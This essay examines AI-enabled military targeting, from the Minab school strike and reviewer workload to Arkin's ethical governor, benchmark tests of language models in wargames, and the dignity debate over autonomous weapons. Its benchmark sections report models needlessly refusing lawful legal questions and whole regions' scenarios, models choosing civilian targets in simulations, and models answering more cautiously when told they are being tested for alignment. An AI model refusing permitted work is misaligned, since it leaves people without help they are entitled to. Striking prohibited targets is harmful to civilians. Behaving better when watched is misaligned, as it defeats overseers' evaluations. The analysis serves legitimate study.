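On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the city of Minab. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports at least 157 deaths, including 120 schoolchildren. Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media gave a total of 182.

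The building was a school, and anyone who looked at recent images could have suspected it. The New York Times (2026) reviewed satellite pictures and found that a fence had separated it from the neighbouring naval base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers were gone, and there were play areas and walls painted blue and pink. A Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times found that the school also had its own website.

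The American intelligence failure is also fairly clear, although the evidence comes from people briefed on the investigation, not a published report. They told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding still labelled the building a military target when it reached Central Command, which was running the war. One analyst had noticed the changes in 2019. But nobody acted on the analyst's note because the relevant computer systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

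AI's role is less clear. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has confirmed that it uses AI and says that people make the final decisions to strike, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside the targeting platform Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this doesn't establish that Claude or Maven suggested the school. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school, and public evidence still doesn't settle the question. The Arms Control Association called AI's role unclear but also reported a preliminary assessment that the school had been on an AI-generated list.

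In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people, not AI. On 19 September, Bloomberg published a fuller account, in which officials described an unreleased Pentagon review. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays the review's main findings. Investigators named flawed intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on AI as causes. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence.

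Some headlines went further than this. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter, blames only AI in its headline but also lists staffing cuts among the causes in its text.

If the officials' account is accurate, some of the staff made an error of omission. They expected a warning and, when none came, assumed the information was good. The West Point experiment could not test for this kind of error. This error also shows that they misunderstood what the software did, since a system that doesn't check the age of its data will give no warning whether the building is a school or a barracks.

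But closer attention to Maven might not have prevented the strike. Semafor points out that reviewers who had the same outdated information and did not compare new satellite photos with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the target.

The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September, according to 凤凰网, although investigators had sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official cited by Egypt Independent attributed the delay to the need for further examination, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Such delays make it difficult for other units to learn from the mistake, as do poor records. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that when journalists and others asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the department said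 it could not determine whether anyone had used AI.

### Twenty reviewers and a thousand recommendations

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives heard five witnesses from human rights groups and research institutes on military AI. They warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI reduces the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The following month, Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, told journalists that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in war (Global Issues, 2026, *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare*).

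These are critics' warnings, not measurements, but staffing figures support them. Armies use targeting software largely because it lets a small staff do more. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Suppose an army has twenty reviewers who each work eight hours a day without a break, for a total of 9,600 minutes a day. Suppose also that a tenth of the software's recommendations are wrong.

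| Recommendations a day | Time for each | Wrong recommendations | Approved if reviewers catch 80% | Approved if reviewers catch 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.6 minutes | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 5,000 | 1.9 minutes | 500 | 100 | 400 |

Reviewers are unlikely to be as careful at the faster pace, so five times as many recommendations would probably lead to more than five times as many mistaken approvals. If they catch 80 per cent of the errors when they have nearly ten minutes but only 20 per cent when they have less than two, mistaken approvals rise from 20 to 400 a day. A commander who saw only the increase in approved targets might think the new pace was a success.

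More accurate software would help less if it also made reviewers complacent. Suppose engineers cut the error rate from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, so that 1,000 recommendations contain 20 errors instead of 100. If the reviewers, who now rarely see a mistake, catch only 20 per cent of the errors instead of 80 per cent, they will approve 16 mistaken recommendations, compared with 20 before.

Reviewers who distrust the software also cause problems. If they wrongly rejected a third of the 900 correct recommendations, the army would miss 300 lawful targets a day, and some of those targets might go on to attack its soldiers or its towns. Commanders would then have a strong incentive to press the reviewers to approve more.

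The army could employ 100 reviewers to keep both the longer reviews and the faster pace, but that would cancel much of the reduction in staff. Amoroso and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear early warning. A missile usually arrives less than 30 minutes after launch, and AI might give leaders more time to think by detecting it sooner. But a false alarm could start a nuclear war, so leaders would have to spend some or all of the extra time checking that the AI was right.

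### Training, evidence, time and test errors

Kahn (2025), the lead researcher on the West Point study, argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that believing a machine is safe because a person oversees it creates a false sense of security. Kahn places more hope in training, testing and organisational rules. Armed forces have an advantage here because they control how their staff train and work far more closely than most companies can.

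Useful training would teach reviewers where a system fails and where it is better than they are. Kahn gives the example of the US Navy, which tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the controls during a catapult launch because the computer flies it more safely. A targeting officer might similarly learn to trust software to measure the distance between two buildings, but never to assume that it has checked how old the images are. The West Point results make it plausible that such training helps, though nobody has yet shown how long the effect lasts or whether it holds in war.

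Training can't show reviewers what is missing from the file, so they also need separate evidence. At Minab, this could have been a new satellite image or a search for the school's website. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Romeo and Conti, who found that the designs that best counter automation bias make people question the output and verify it independently. An army could require an officer to examine the images and write down what the building is before seeing the software's label, much as the cadets had to identify the aircraft before receiving advice. Adding explanations to the display is less reliable, because explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

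The value of a second reviewer also depends on whether they have different information from the first. If the first catches 80 of 100 errors, and the second has different information and catches 80 per cent of the rest, four errors get through. If both use the same old map, the second may miss all 20 that the first missed. Adding a second review would also halve the time for each review, from 9.6 minutes to 4.8, unless the army hired more people.

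A *time floor*, or minimum time for each review, would stop the software from setting the pace. With a floor of ten minutes, twenty reviewers could approve at most 960 targets a day however many the software proposed, and the rest would have to wait. The floor would need exceptions for emergencies, such as a missile flying towards a ship, but there is rarely a good reason to rush the review of a building that has stood in the same place for ten years. A floor can't ensure that reviewers use the time to think. An officer who has already decided to approve a target can spend nine of the ten minutes waiting, and is more likely to do so if superiors still reward staff for the number of targets they approve.

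An army also needs to measure whether reviewers catch the software's errors, which tests of the software alone won't show. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that evaluations of AI models reveal little about how people use them under pressure and within a military hierarchy. Planting test errors in the software's output would show whether reviewers catch them. Airport security services already do this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to see whether screeners notice.

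A targeting unit could test its reviewers by planting errors in their queue, such as a hospital with an outdated military label, and electronically blocking them from ever reaching a crew with weapons. The unit would know the right answers, which it seldom does for real targets. If reviewers caught ten of 50 planted errors in a week, their catch rate would be about 20 per cent and, even allowing for the small sample, almost certainly below 35 per cent. The planted errors would also remind reviewers that the next recommendation might be wrong, which could offset some of the complacency that accurate software encourages.

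The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, since reviewers could learn to spot crude fakes while still missing real errors, such as those caused by an outdated map. Little public evidence exists on how well the method would work in targeting. Testing reviewers would achieve nothing if commanders ignored the results, so a unit could decide in advance that when its reviewers catch fewer than, say, 80 per cent of the planted errors, it will cut the number of recommendations they receive each day until they catch more.

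## Building legal and ethical limits into the software

Hurried reviewers will miss some unlawful targets. Fewer such targets would reach them if the software that proposes or carries out attacks complied with the law of war. Engineers can write the law as rules that a program checks one by one, or they can train a language model to follow the law without being sure that it will.

### How the ethical governor works

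The best-known attempt to write legal and ethical limits into software is the ethical governor, which the American roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues demonstrated in 2009 with US Army funding. They named it after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that release a weapon, and it blocks any attack that fails one of its checks.

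Suppose a drone's control software proposes to bomb a group of enemy soldiers. The governor first turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". It treats the soldiers as identified only if the certainty of the identification is above a threshold someone set before the mission.

It then compares the statements with a list of prohibitions. Some come from the law of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, and nobody can change these without two-key permission. Others come from the rules of engagement for that mission. If any prohibition applies, the governor suppresses the attack and reports the reason. If none applies, it looks for an order that requires an attack, such as an instruction to destroy enemy convoys. Without such an order, the drone also holds fire.

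The last check concerns civilian harm. The governor takes the most effective weapon available, tries different release points, discards those that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one that would cause the least destruction. It then consults a table whose values Arkin and colleagues made up for the demonstration.

| Military importance of the target | Most civilian harm allowed |
|---|---|
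| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

If the expected harm is too great, the governor tries a less powerful weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, it suppresses the attack.

In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The drone had identified them correctly and they were inside the kill zone, but the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, and allowed the attack even though it might kill the people in the taxi.

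The procedure is flawed because the governor accepts the first weapon that causes tolerable harm, so it never checked whether a smaller one would spare the taxi. The drone also carried four Hellfire missiles. According to the demonstration's figures, each Hellfire endangered civilians within 20 feet and had a 20 per cent chance of destroying the convoy, while the bomb endangered civilians within 2,000 feet and had a 90 per cent chance. If the missiles' chances were independent, firing all four would have had about a 59 per cent chance of destroying the convoy. A commander who takes precautions seriously would at least have considered that option.

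### Errors the governor cannot detect

The governor's checks depend on the accuracy of the labels it receives. In district B, the targeting software wrongly flagged 198 civilians as fighters. If a governor received the label "fighter" for each of them, its ban on attacking civilians would not block any of those attacks. The school in Minab was still listed as a military target in the American intelligence data, so a governor that relied on those data would not have had the school on its list of protected sites. The certainty threshold helps only when the software is less certain about its mistakes than about its correct answers.

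Arkin and colleagues acknowledged this, calling accurate identification in the confusion of battle a major assumption of their research, though they believed engineers would eventually achieve it. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, an essay defending Arkin, replies that the difficulty depends on the task. In its autonomous mode, Britain's Brimstone missile only has to tell tanks from passenger vehicles within a limited area. A robot guarding a checkpoint would have to make much finer distinctions.

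In October 2015, American forces attacked the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The essay also argues that a drone with Arkin's governor would not have fired on the hospital, because the mission data would normally include the coordinates of hospitals. The governor is best suited to cases like this, since a hospital does not move and the rule is simple. But the protection would have depended on someone loading the right coordinates and no one overriding the governor.

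Critics also object that nobody can write a rule for every situation in war. The essay accepts this limit on Arkin's method and proposes adding software that learns moral habits from examples, much as children do. Arkin has opposed this because operators could not reliably predict what such a machine would do, and the machine could not reconstruct its reasons. The essay answers that people are unpredictable too, and often invent their reasons afterwards. That is true, but a commander who sends out a weapon has a legal duty to anticipate its effects, so Arkin's objection is serious.

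### Whether software can compute proportionality

To apply the rule of proportionality, a program would need a forecast of the civilian harm, a list of the harms that count, and a way to weigh them against the expected military advantage.

Software can help most with the forecast. Just Security's *The Principle of Proportionality in the DoD Law of War Manual* describes how heavily American commanders already rely on computer models of collateral damage. But lawyers disagree about what the forecast should include. Under the American manual, commanders should count the patients who would soon die if an attack on a power plant cut off a hospital's electricity, but may ignore more remote harms. The ICRC and some states want commanders to count more of these knock-on effects. Lawyers also disagree about whether wounded soldiers and military medics count. A programmer would have to take a side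 in each dispute, and so would help decide whose lives the software counts.

The weighing is even harder to program because there is no agreed formula for it. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested how reliably people make this judgment. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, they surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries who study the law or ethics of war, and 234 military officers. Unlike members of the public, the experts and officers responded well to the relevant facts of a case. But *In Bello Proportionality*, a later philosophical article on the study, reports that the experts were not reasonably close to agreement on how many civilian deaths were acceptable. It concludes that their disagreement casts serious doubt on their ability to give practical guidance.

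This disagreement makes it hard to replace the invented table in Arkin's governor with a real one. Engineers could average the experts' answers, but that would hide the disagreement without resolving it. The military side of the comparison is also uncertain. Bohrer and Osiel's *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels* finds no clear answer in international law on how far an army may increase civilian deaths to protect its own soldiers.

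Software can still make some comparisons without a scale. Suppose there are three ways to destroy a launcher.

| Option | Chance of success | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb by day | 80% | 3 |
| Large bomb at night | 80% | 1 |
| Small bomb at night | 60% | 0.2 |

A program can reject the daytime attack, because the same bomb at night works just as well and kills fewer civilians. To choose between the two night attacks, somebody has to decide whether an extra 20 percentage points of success is worth 0.8 expected deaths. Somebody also has to decide whether either attack is acceptable at all, which depends on what the launcher would do if it survived.

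The US military has used numbers of this kind to decide who makes the judgment. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) summarises historical accounts according to which a strike in the 2003 invasion of Iraq needed approval from the defence secretary or the president if planners expected about 30 civilian deaths. That figure was not a legal limit, since a strike expected to kill five people could be disproportionate and one expected to kill 40 might not be. A program can apply such a threshold reliably, but a result below it does not prove that the attack is lawful.

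### Human soldiers as the standard

Arkin proposes judging a machine's conduct in war against that of the average human soldier, and does not claim it would be perfect. He draws on a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, some of whom admitted to committing or witnessing war crimes. *Warfare* (2026), a legal discussion of autonomous weapons, cites research suggesting that up to 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines would not report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. A machine has no comrades to avenge or protect, and it can hold fire when the situation is uncertain because it does not have to protect itself.

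It is reasonable to compare machines with real soldiers instead of ideal ones. But the figures on reporting do not measure how often soldiers kill unlawfully, and the governor's demonstrations were simulations, so neither source gives an error rate for the comparison. Soldiers and machines also have to be compared on the same task, because a machine that never takes revenge may still be worse than a frightened young soldier at telling civilians from combatants.

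The benefit also depends on the army that programs the machine. Arkin's system holds fire by default, but another army could make firing the default. Even in Arkin's design, a person can override the governor. Arkin told Hyman, a technology writer, that an override would send a message to military lawyers for later review, which might discourage soldiers from attacking illegally. He did not know whether the Department of Defense would ever use the system.

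### Ninety simulated crises

Armed forces also want language models to help with planning. Thunderforge, an American project that began in 2025, aims to use them to draft operational plans and test courses of action in automated wargames. A language model has no separate list of prohibitions like the governor's unless engineers add one. Whether its output complies with the law depends largely on its training, so researchers have to test it to find out.

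Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in simulated air wars. In each simulation, one model played all six fictional nations for 14 turns. Each nation could choose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, which ranged from sending messages to bombing a hospital. Each model played 30 simulations, ten set in each of three regions.

Drinkall measured how often the models attacked purely civilian targets, such as refugee camps, and dual-use targets, such as railway stations and power plants, which may be lawful to attack in some circumstances. To measure how much harm the models tolerated, Drinkall assigned each type of civilian or dual-use target an expected number of deaths, averaged from three real attacks. A bridge counted as five deaths and a hospital as 210. Drinkall used these values to calculate the average for all such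 strikes and to find the worst single strike in each simulation.

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any attack on a civilian target | 66.7% | About a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian targets attacked per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use targets attacked per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
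| Expected deaths per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

LLaMA-3.1 was significantly more likely than GPT-4o or Gemini-2.5 to attack a civilian target at least once. The difference between GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 could have been due to chance. All three models chose more harmful targets as the crises went on, which a single-question test would not show.

The attacks on civilian targets were also concentrated in some of the simulations. GPT-4o averaged 1.5 per simulation but made none in about two-thirds of them, so it averaged roughly 4.5 in the rest. The other two models averaged just over five in the simulations where they made any. Perhaps one attack on a city prompted others in return, since the same model played every side.

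Drinkall found little regional bias. The models did not attack civilian targets significantly more often in any one of the Middle East, Eastern Europe or the South China Sea than in the others. There were some exceptions for dual-use targets. Gemini-2.5 attacked 82 per cent more of them in the Middle East, and 56 per cent more in Eastern Europe, than in the South China Sea. LLaMA-3.1 attacked 48 per cent more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea.

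These results are too weak to show that the models treat regions equally. With ten simulations per region, a model could attack civilian targets in one simulation for one region and five for another, and a standard test would not find the difference significant. Because the study compared regions, it also could not detect bias against an ethnic group within a region.

Drinkall accepts that the design may have encouraged violence, because half of the 30 available actions were military strikes. A real staff would not normally list a refugee camp as a possible target. The results are therefore better evidence that the models differ and can choose prohibited targets than of how often they would choose them in a headquarters.

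### Knowing the rules and keeping them

GPT-4o does very well on questions about what the rules are. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and the US military's ethics regulations. Other language models drafted the questions from the official texts, and people checked them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 tied for first with 95.4 per cent, and the weakest model scored 81.1 per cent. With three options per question, guessing would give about 33 per cent.

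One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the civilian harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can get this right without deciding whether 15 deaths are excessive, which a commander would have to decide. Some questions have little to do with combat, such as one about checking a senior officer's financial disclosures.

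GPT-4o also refuses most requests that are openly unlawful. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight models 322 prompts, based on 161 customary rules, that asked for violations of the law of war. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of these prompts and that GPT-4o refused more than 98 per cent.

GPT-4o can usually identify the correct rule and refuse a request to break it, yet it attacked civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. One plausible explanation is that nobody in those simulations asked it to do anything unlawful. It was pursuing a nation's aims over many turns, and prohibited actions were among its options. Drinkall therefore argues that counting refusals is not enough to assess legal risk.

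But the scores of 95 per cent and one-third are not on the same scale. ARMOR's score is per question, whereas Drinkall's is per simulation, and each simulation could contain up to 252 actions (six nations, 14 turns and three actions each). If the nations used all of them, GPT-4o attacked a civilian target in about 0.6 per cent of its actions, so it broke the rules less often than it answered ARMOR's questions about them wrongly (4.6 per cent).

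The low rate per action is not very reassuring in war, where a single attack on a hospital is a serious violation even in a long campaign. The two studies also used different tasks and may have used different versions of GPT-4o, so they can't show how often the model breaks a rule it has just stated correctly. To measure that, researchers would have to ask a model during a simulation whether an attack was lawful, then see whether it chose the attack anyway.

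### Tests of later models

Companies have since replaced the models in Drinkall's study. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The scenarios left out the names of countries and places and included legal problems such as human shields and protected buildings. The models had to write a plan instead of choosing from a list. *WARBENCH* measured how often the models mentioned the legal limits that applied and how often their plans followed those limits.

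| Model | Legal limits mentioned | Legal limits respected | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 70.1% | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The largest models did far better than the small ones that can run on a laptop, although an army might want a small model for units without a reliable connection. Even with a 92 per cent chance of respecting each limit, a model that had to respect five separate limits would break at least one in about a third of its plans.

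Models that complied with fewer limits also mentioned fewer of them, so Li and colleagues think most violations happened because a model failed to detect that a rule applied. The most common violations were disproportionate force (38 per cent) and attacks on protected sites (27 per cent). Five of the models could reason at length before answering, and when they did, the share of limits they complied with rose by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest telling a model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything.

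Better legal knowledge would not make up for bad intelligence. When Li and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the tactical information with conflicting reports, Claude Opus 4.6's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48. The models tended to choose one report and ignore the contradiction instead of becoming more cautious. The governor has a similar weakness because it depends on its labels, but a language model can also write a persuasive plan based on the wrong report.

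One weakness of the scoring is that the three models that judged the plans, using checklists written by military lawyers, were also among the models being tested. In a trial on 27 scenarios, they agreed with human experts in 85 to 93 per cent of cases. A majority vote may have corrected some of their mistakes, but a gap of three or four points between leading models is weak evidence that one is better.

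A more recent experiment raises a doubt about all such tests. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of the prompts began with an extra sentence saying that this was a test of the model's alignment with human values. That sentence reduced the average answer from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing to start a war.

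The sentence also changed which factor had the largest effect on the models' answers, from the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models to civilian casualties for 12. This happened mainly because success and public support came to matter less. Chupilkin found no clear overall increase in the weight the models gave to civilian deaths.

Chupilkin's question was about starting a war, so the numbers don't apply to targeting. But a planning model may behave better in an obvious test than it will in use. Chupilkin recommends comparing tests whose purpose is stated with tests whose purpose isn't. An army could, for example, mix test cases into ordinary exercises.

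Other apparently minor changes can affect a model's decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed what models decided. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, in four languages, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. If similar differences occur in targeting, two allies could describe the same truck in different languages and receive different advice about whether to attack it.

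### Refusing lawful requests

A company that trains a public chatbot usually can't check who is using it, and few members of the public have a good reason to ask when they may open fire on someone. So it makes sense to train the model to refuse many requests about violence, even if it sometimes turns away a novelist or a historian. But soldiers routinely ask when they may open fire, and the answer may be that it is forbidden.

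All the questions in ARMOR were about official rules, so Johns and colleagues treated every refusal as a mistake. Refusals were rare. Only six models appear in their table of refusals, and the highest rate was 1.7 per cent, or nine of the 519 questions. Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some refusals, even when the question was about limits on the use of weapons. Qwen 3 Next 80B, a Chinese model, refused questions about the law of neutrality, perhaps because they mentioned borders and sovereignty.

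Johns and colleagues argue that even a few refusals matter because they tend to occur in high-stakes situations, such as when an officer asks how to treat a prisoner. If the model doesn't answer, the officer has to decide without its help. This argument is good when applied to legal advice but weaker for target recommendations, where a refusal may only delay an attack until a person has looked at it more carefully.

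Refusals were much more common in WARBENCH, where models had to plan operations, but they were a poor guide to whether a model respected the law. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, yet its plans respected fewer legal limits. Refusals also varied by region. The three leading commercial models refused every scenario based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, even when the countries weren't named. No model refused any scenario based on wars in the former Soviet Union, although these involved similar violence. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to companies' policies on politically sensitive subjects. Such refusals would give some protection to civilians in one region but not the other.

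Even a low rate of mistaken refusals could undermine the useful ones. Suppose officers send a model 1,000 requests, of which 20 are unlawful, and it refuses 98 per cent of the unlawful requests and 1.7 per cent of the lawful ones. It will correctly refuse about 20 requests and wrongly refuse about 17. Officers who find that nearly half of all refusals are mistaken may stop taking them seriously, and commanders may ask for a model that refuses less. Training the model to refuse fewer requests of every kind would also let through more of the unlawful ones. The model would have to learn to tell lawful requests from unlawful ones that use the same words, which is difficult when the difference lies in facts the request leaves out. For example, an officer could ask for the best time to strike a building in the same words whether he knew it to be a barracks or a school.

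Johns and colleagues recommend training models on military rules and having a separate program check each answer, with doubtful cases going to a person. The checker would do much the same job as Arkin's governor, but it could read a written plan. The trial of WARBENCH's judges gives some idea of how well this might work. With the lawyers' checklists, five models agreed with human experts in 89 per cent of cases on average. Without the checklists, they agreed in only 71 per cent and wrongly objected to lawful plans about three times as often. Even with them, the figures imply that the models missed about one violation in six, so officers would still have to examine the plans that the checker had passed.

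## Dignity, responsibility and the case for autonomous weapons

Suppose engineers build a munition that obeys the law of war and makes no more mistakes about one group than about another. An army sends it to attack enemy soldiers, and it kills a 19-year-old conscript, a lawful target, while he is filling his water bottle at a stream. Many critics of autonomous weapons think the army has still wronged him, because no person decided that he should die. Others worry that if the munition had killed a farmer instead, nobody could fairly be blamed. Defenders of these weapons reply that frightened soldiers might have killed both men.

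### A death that nobody decided

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, set out the dignity argument in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He asked whether it might be wrong to let autonomous weapons decide whom to kill even if they could obey the law and would save lives overall. If it is wrong, he argued, no degree of technical skill can justify using them.

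Heyns believed that whoever takes a life should weigh the loss and accept responsibility for it. In his view, a machine can't do this because it has no morality and no life of its own to lose. An army that leaves the decision to a machine therefore kills a person without anyone having considered that person's life, much as a farmer kills pests with pesticide. Human Rights Watch adds that the software reduces the person to data points. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Heyns cites, thinks the law of war already implies that a human must decide to use lethal force, so any killing without such a decision is arbitrary, however accurate the machine. Some states have since taken up the dignity argument in the UN talks, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018).

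Heyns also compared killing to criminal justice. People let machines judge whether a tennis ball was out, but not whether a defendant is guilty, and courts are reluctant even to try someone who is absent. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a defendant, an enemy soldier such as the conscript gets no hearing, even from a human sniper.

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer argue that campaigners for a ban should put dignity first. One advantage is that better sensors can't refute the dignity argument, though they may one day refute the claim that machines can't tell civilians from fighters.

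### Bombs and mines understand nothing either

Few people think that mortars violate human dignity, even though a mortar shell doesn't understand death. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, points out that a soldier who fires a mortar towards enemy positions may never learn who died, or why that person died rather than another. During the Kosovo war, NATO crews dropped bombs from 15,000 feet on targets they never saw.

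Leveringhaus distinguishes a person's choice to send a weapon against enemy soldiers from the weapon's "choice" of which soldiers to attack. He doubts that the weapon's "choice" insults a conscript any more than the bad luck of standing where a shell lands.

Supporters of the dignity argument could accept the comparison and condemn the other weapons too. Heyns did this for landmines, and thought such concerns had contributed to the ban on them. But by the same reasoning, supporters would seem to have to condemn mortars and high-altitude bombing, and most don't want to go that far. They could instead point out that the munition, unlike a shell, picks out the conscript by comparing him with a description, a task that armies have otherwise given to people.

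This difference is real, but it may not support a ban on all autonomous weapons. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, the philosopher Leonard Kahn, who was not part of the West Point study, argues that such a ban needs a feature that all autonomous weapons share, that no other weapons have, and that always violates dignity. Critics have not agreed on one, and each obvious candidate either applies to other weapons too or leaves out some autonomous weapons.

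| Possible feature | Autonomous weapons without it | Other systems with it |
|---|---|---|
| No person chooses which individual dies | Few, if any | Mortars, high-altitude bombs |
| Software sorts people by their data | The Harpy, which looks for radars | Decision support systems that propose people as targets |
| Nobody can call off the attack | Munitions with an operator on the loop | Grenades, artillery shells |

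A narrower ban, covering only weapons that select people as targets, would fit the argument better. All of these weapons sort people by data, but so do tools like Lavender, so critics who rely on this objection should also object to some decision support systems. Pfaff suggests in *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge) that people who act on a decision support system's output preserve respect for those affected, as long as they still make the decision to kill. But an officer who checks only that the target is male has hardly made that decision.

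Leonard Kahn also argues that dignity can count in favour of autonomous weapons. In one of his examples, an officer fighting a just war must capture a position, but expects the only available soldiers to attack civilians. Advanced autonomous weapons would make such attacks much less likely. Kahn thinks dignity permits the officer to use the weapons, and requires it if capturing the position would also prevent large-scale abuse of civilians. He accepts that killing by machine may express contempt for enemy soldiers, but considers it worse to neglect a chance to protect people who have chosen not to fight.

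The example assumes that the weapons work and leaves out other options, such as replacing the company's commander. It is still a serious problem for an absolute ban based on dignity, because such a ban would let civilians die to spare soldiers a disrespectful kind of death.

### The power to hold fire

Leveringhaus thinks that what is lost is instead the possibility of a soldier choosing not to shoot. A human soldier who saw the conscript at the stream could lawfully shoot him, but might decide not to. Soldiers have often declined to fire at an enemy, even under orders. The munition will attack the conscript once it has selected him. Engineers could program it to spare soldiers who are fetching water, but that would only add another rule, which would not protect a soldier who was reading a letter.

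Heyns similarly warned against replacing soldiers with machines that meet the minimum standard of conduct but can never exceed it. His point explains what the munition lacks without implying that every mortar shell is an affront to dignity.

The conclusion is weaker because the conscript has no right to mercy. Leveringhaus accepts that saving enough lives could justify giving up the chance of mercy, but he says those who want the weapons must prove that the weapons would save that many.

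### Sparrow on respect and convention

In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow tries to defend the idea that killing by machine is disrespectful. He begins with Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, people must treat those they attack as persons. He concedes that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon might do this, just as an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates might, even though neither knows exactly who will die.

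So Sparrow turns to social convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is wrong because it expresses contempt, even though the dead person does not suffer, and each society partly decides what counts as mutilation. Similarly, if people widely regard sending a machine to kill as contemptuous, an army that sends one shows contempt for its enemy. Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes the case against autonomous weapons weaker than critics would like, but he thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty banning them.

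The evidence for such a convention is mixed. In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* (2022), Richard Dean notes that 55 per cent of respondents in the 2013 survey Sparrow relied on opposed autonomous weapons, but nobody asked them why. In a 2021 survey by Human Rights Watch, about 61 per cent were opposed, and two-thirds of those, or about 40 per cent of all respondents, said that machines should not be allowed to kill. According to Exploring ChatGPT's *AI Ethics Says Slow Down*, a 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries found that people were most uneasy about fully autonomous lethal force. That unease fits Sparrow's claim, although people can also be uneasy about a weapon because they expect it to malfunction.

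Dean's main objection is that even a genuine convention gives an army only a weak reason to comply. If an enemy believes that copper contaminates the soul and asks not to be shot with it, an army with equally good copper-free ammunition should use that instead. But if copper bullets would end the war sooner and with much less suffering, the request loses most of its force. Some conventions may deserve no weight at all, and Dean gives the example of an enemy that considers only soldiers of northern European descent worthy opponents.

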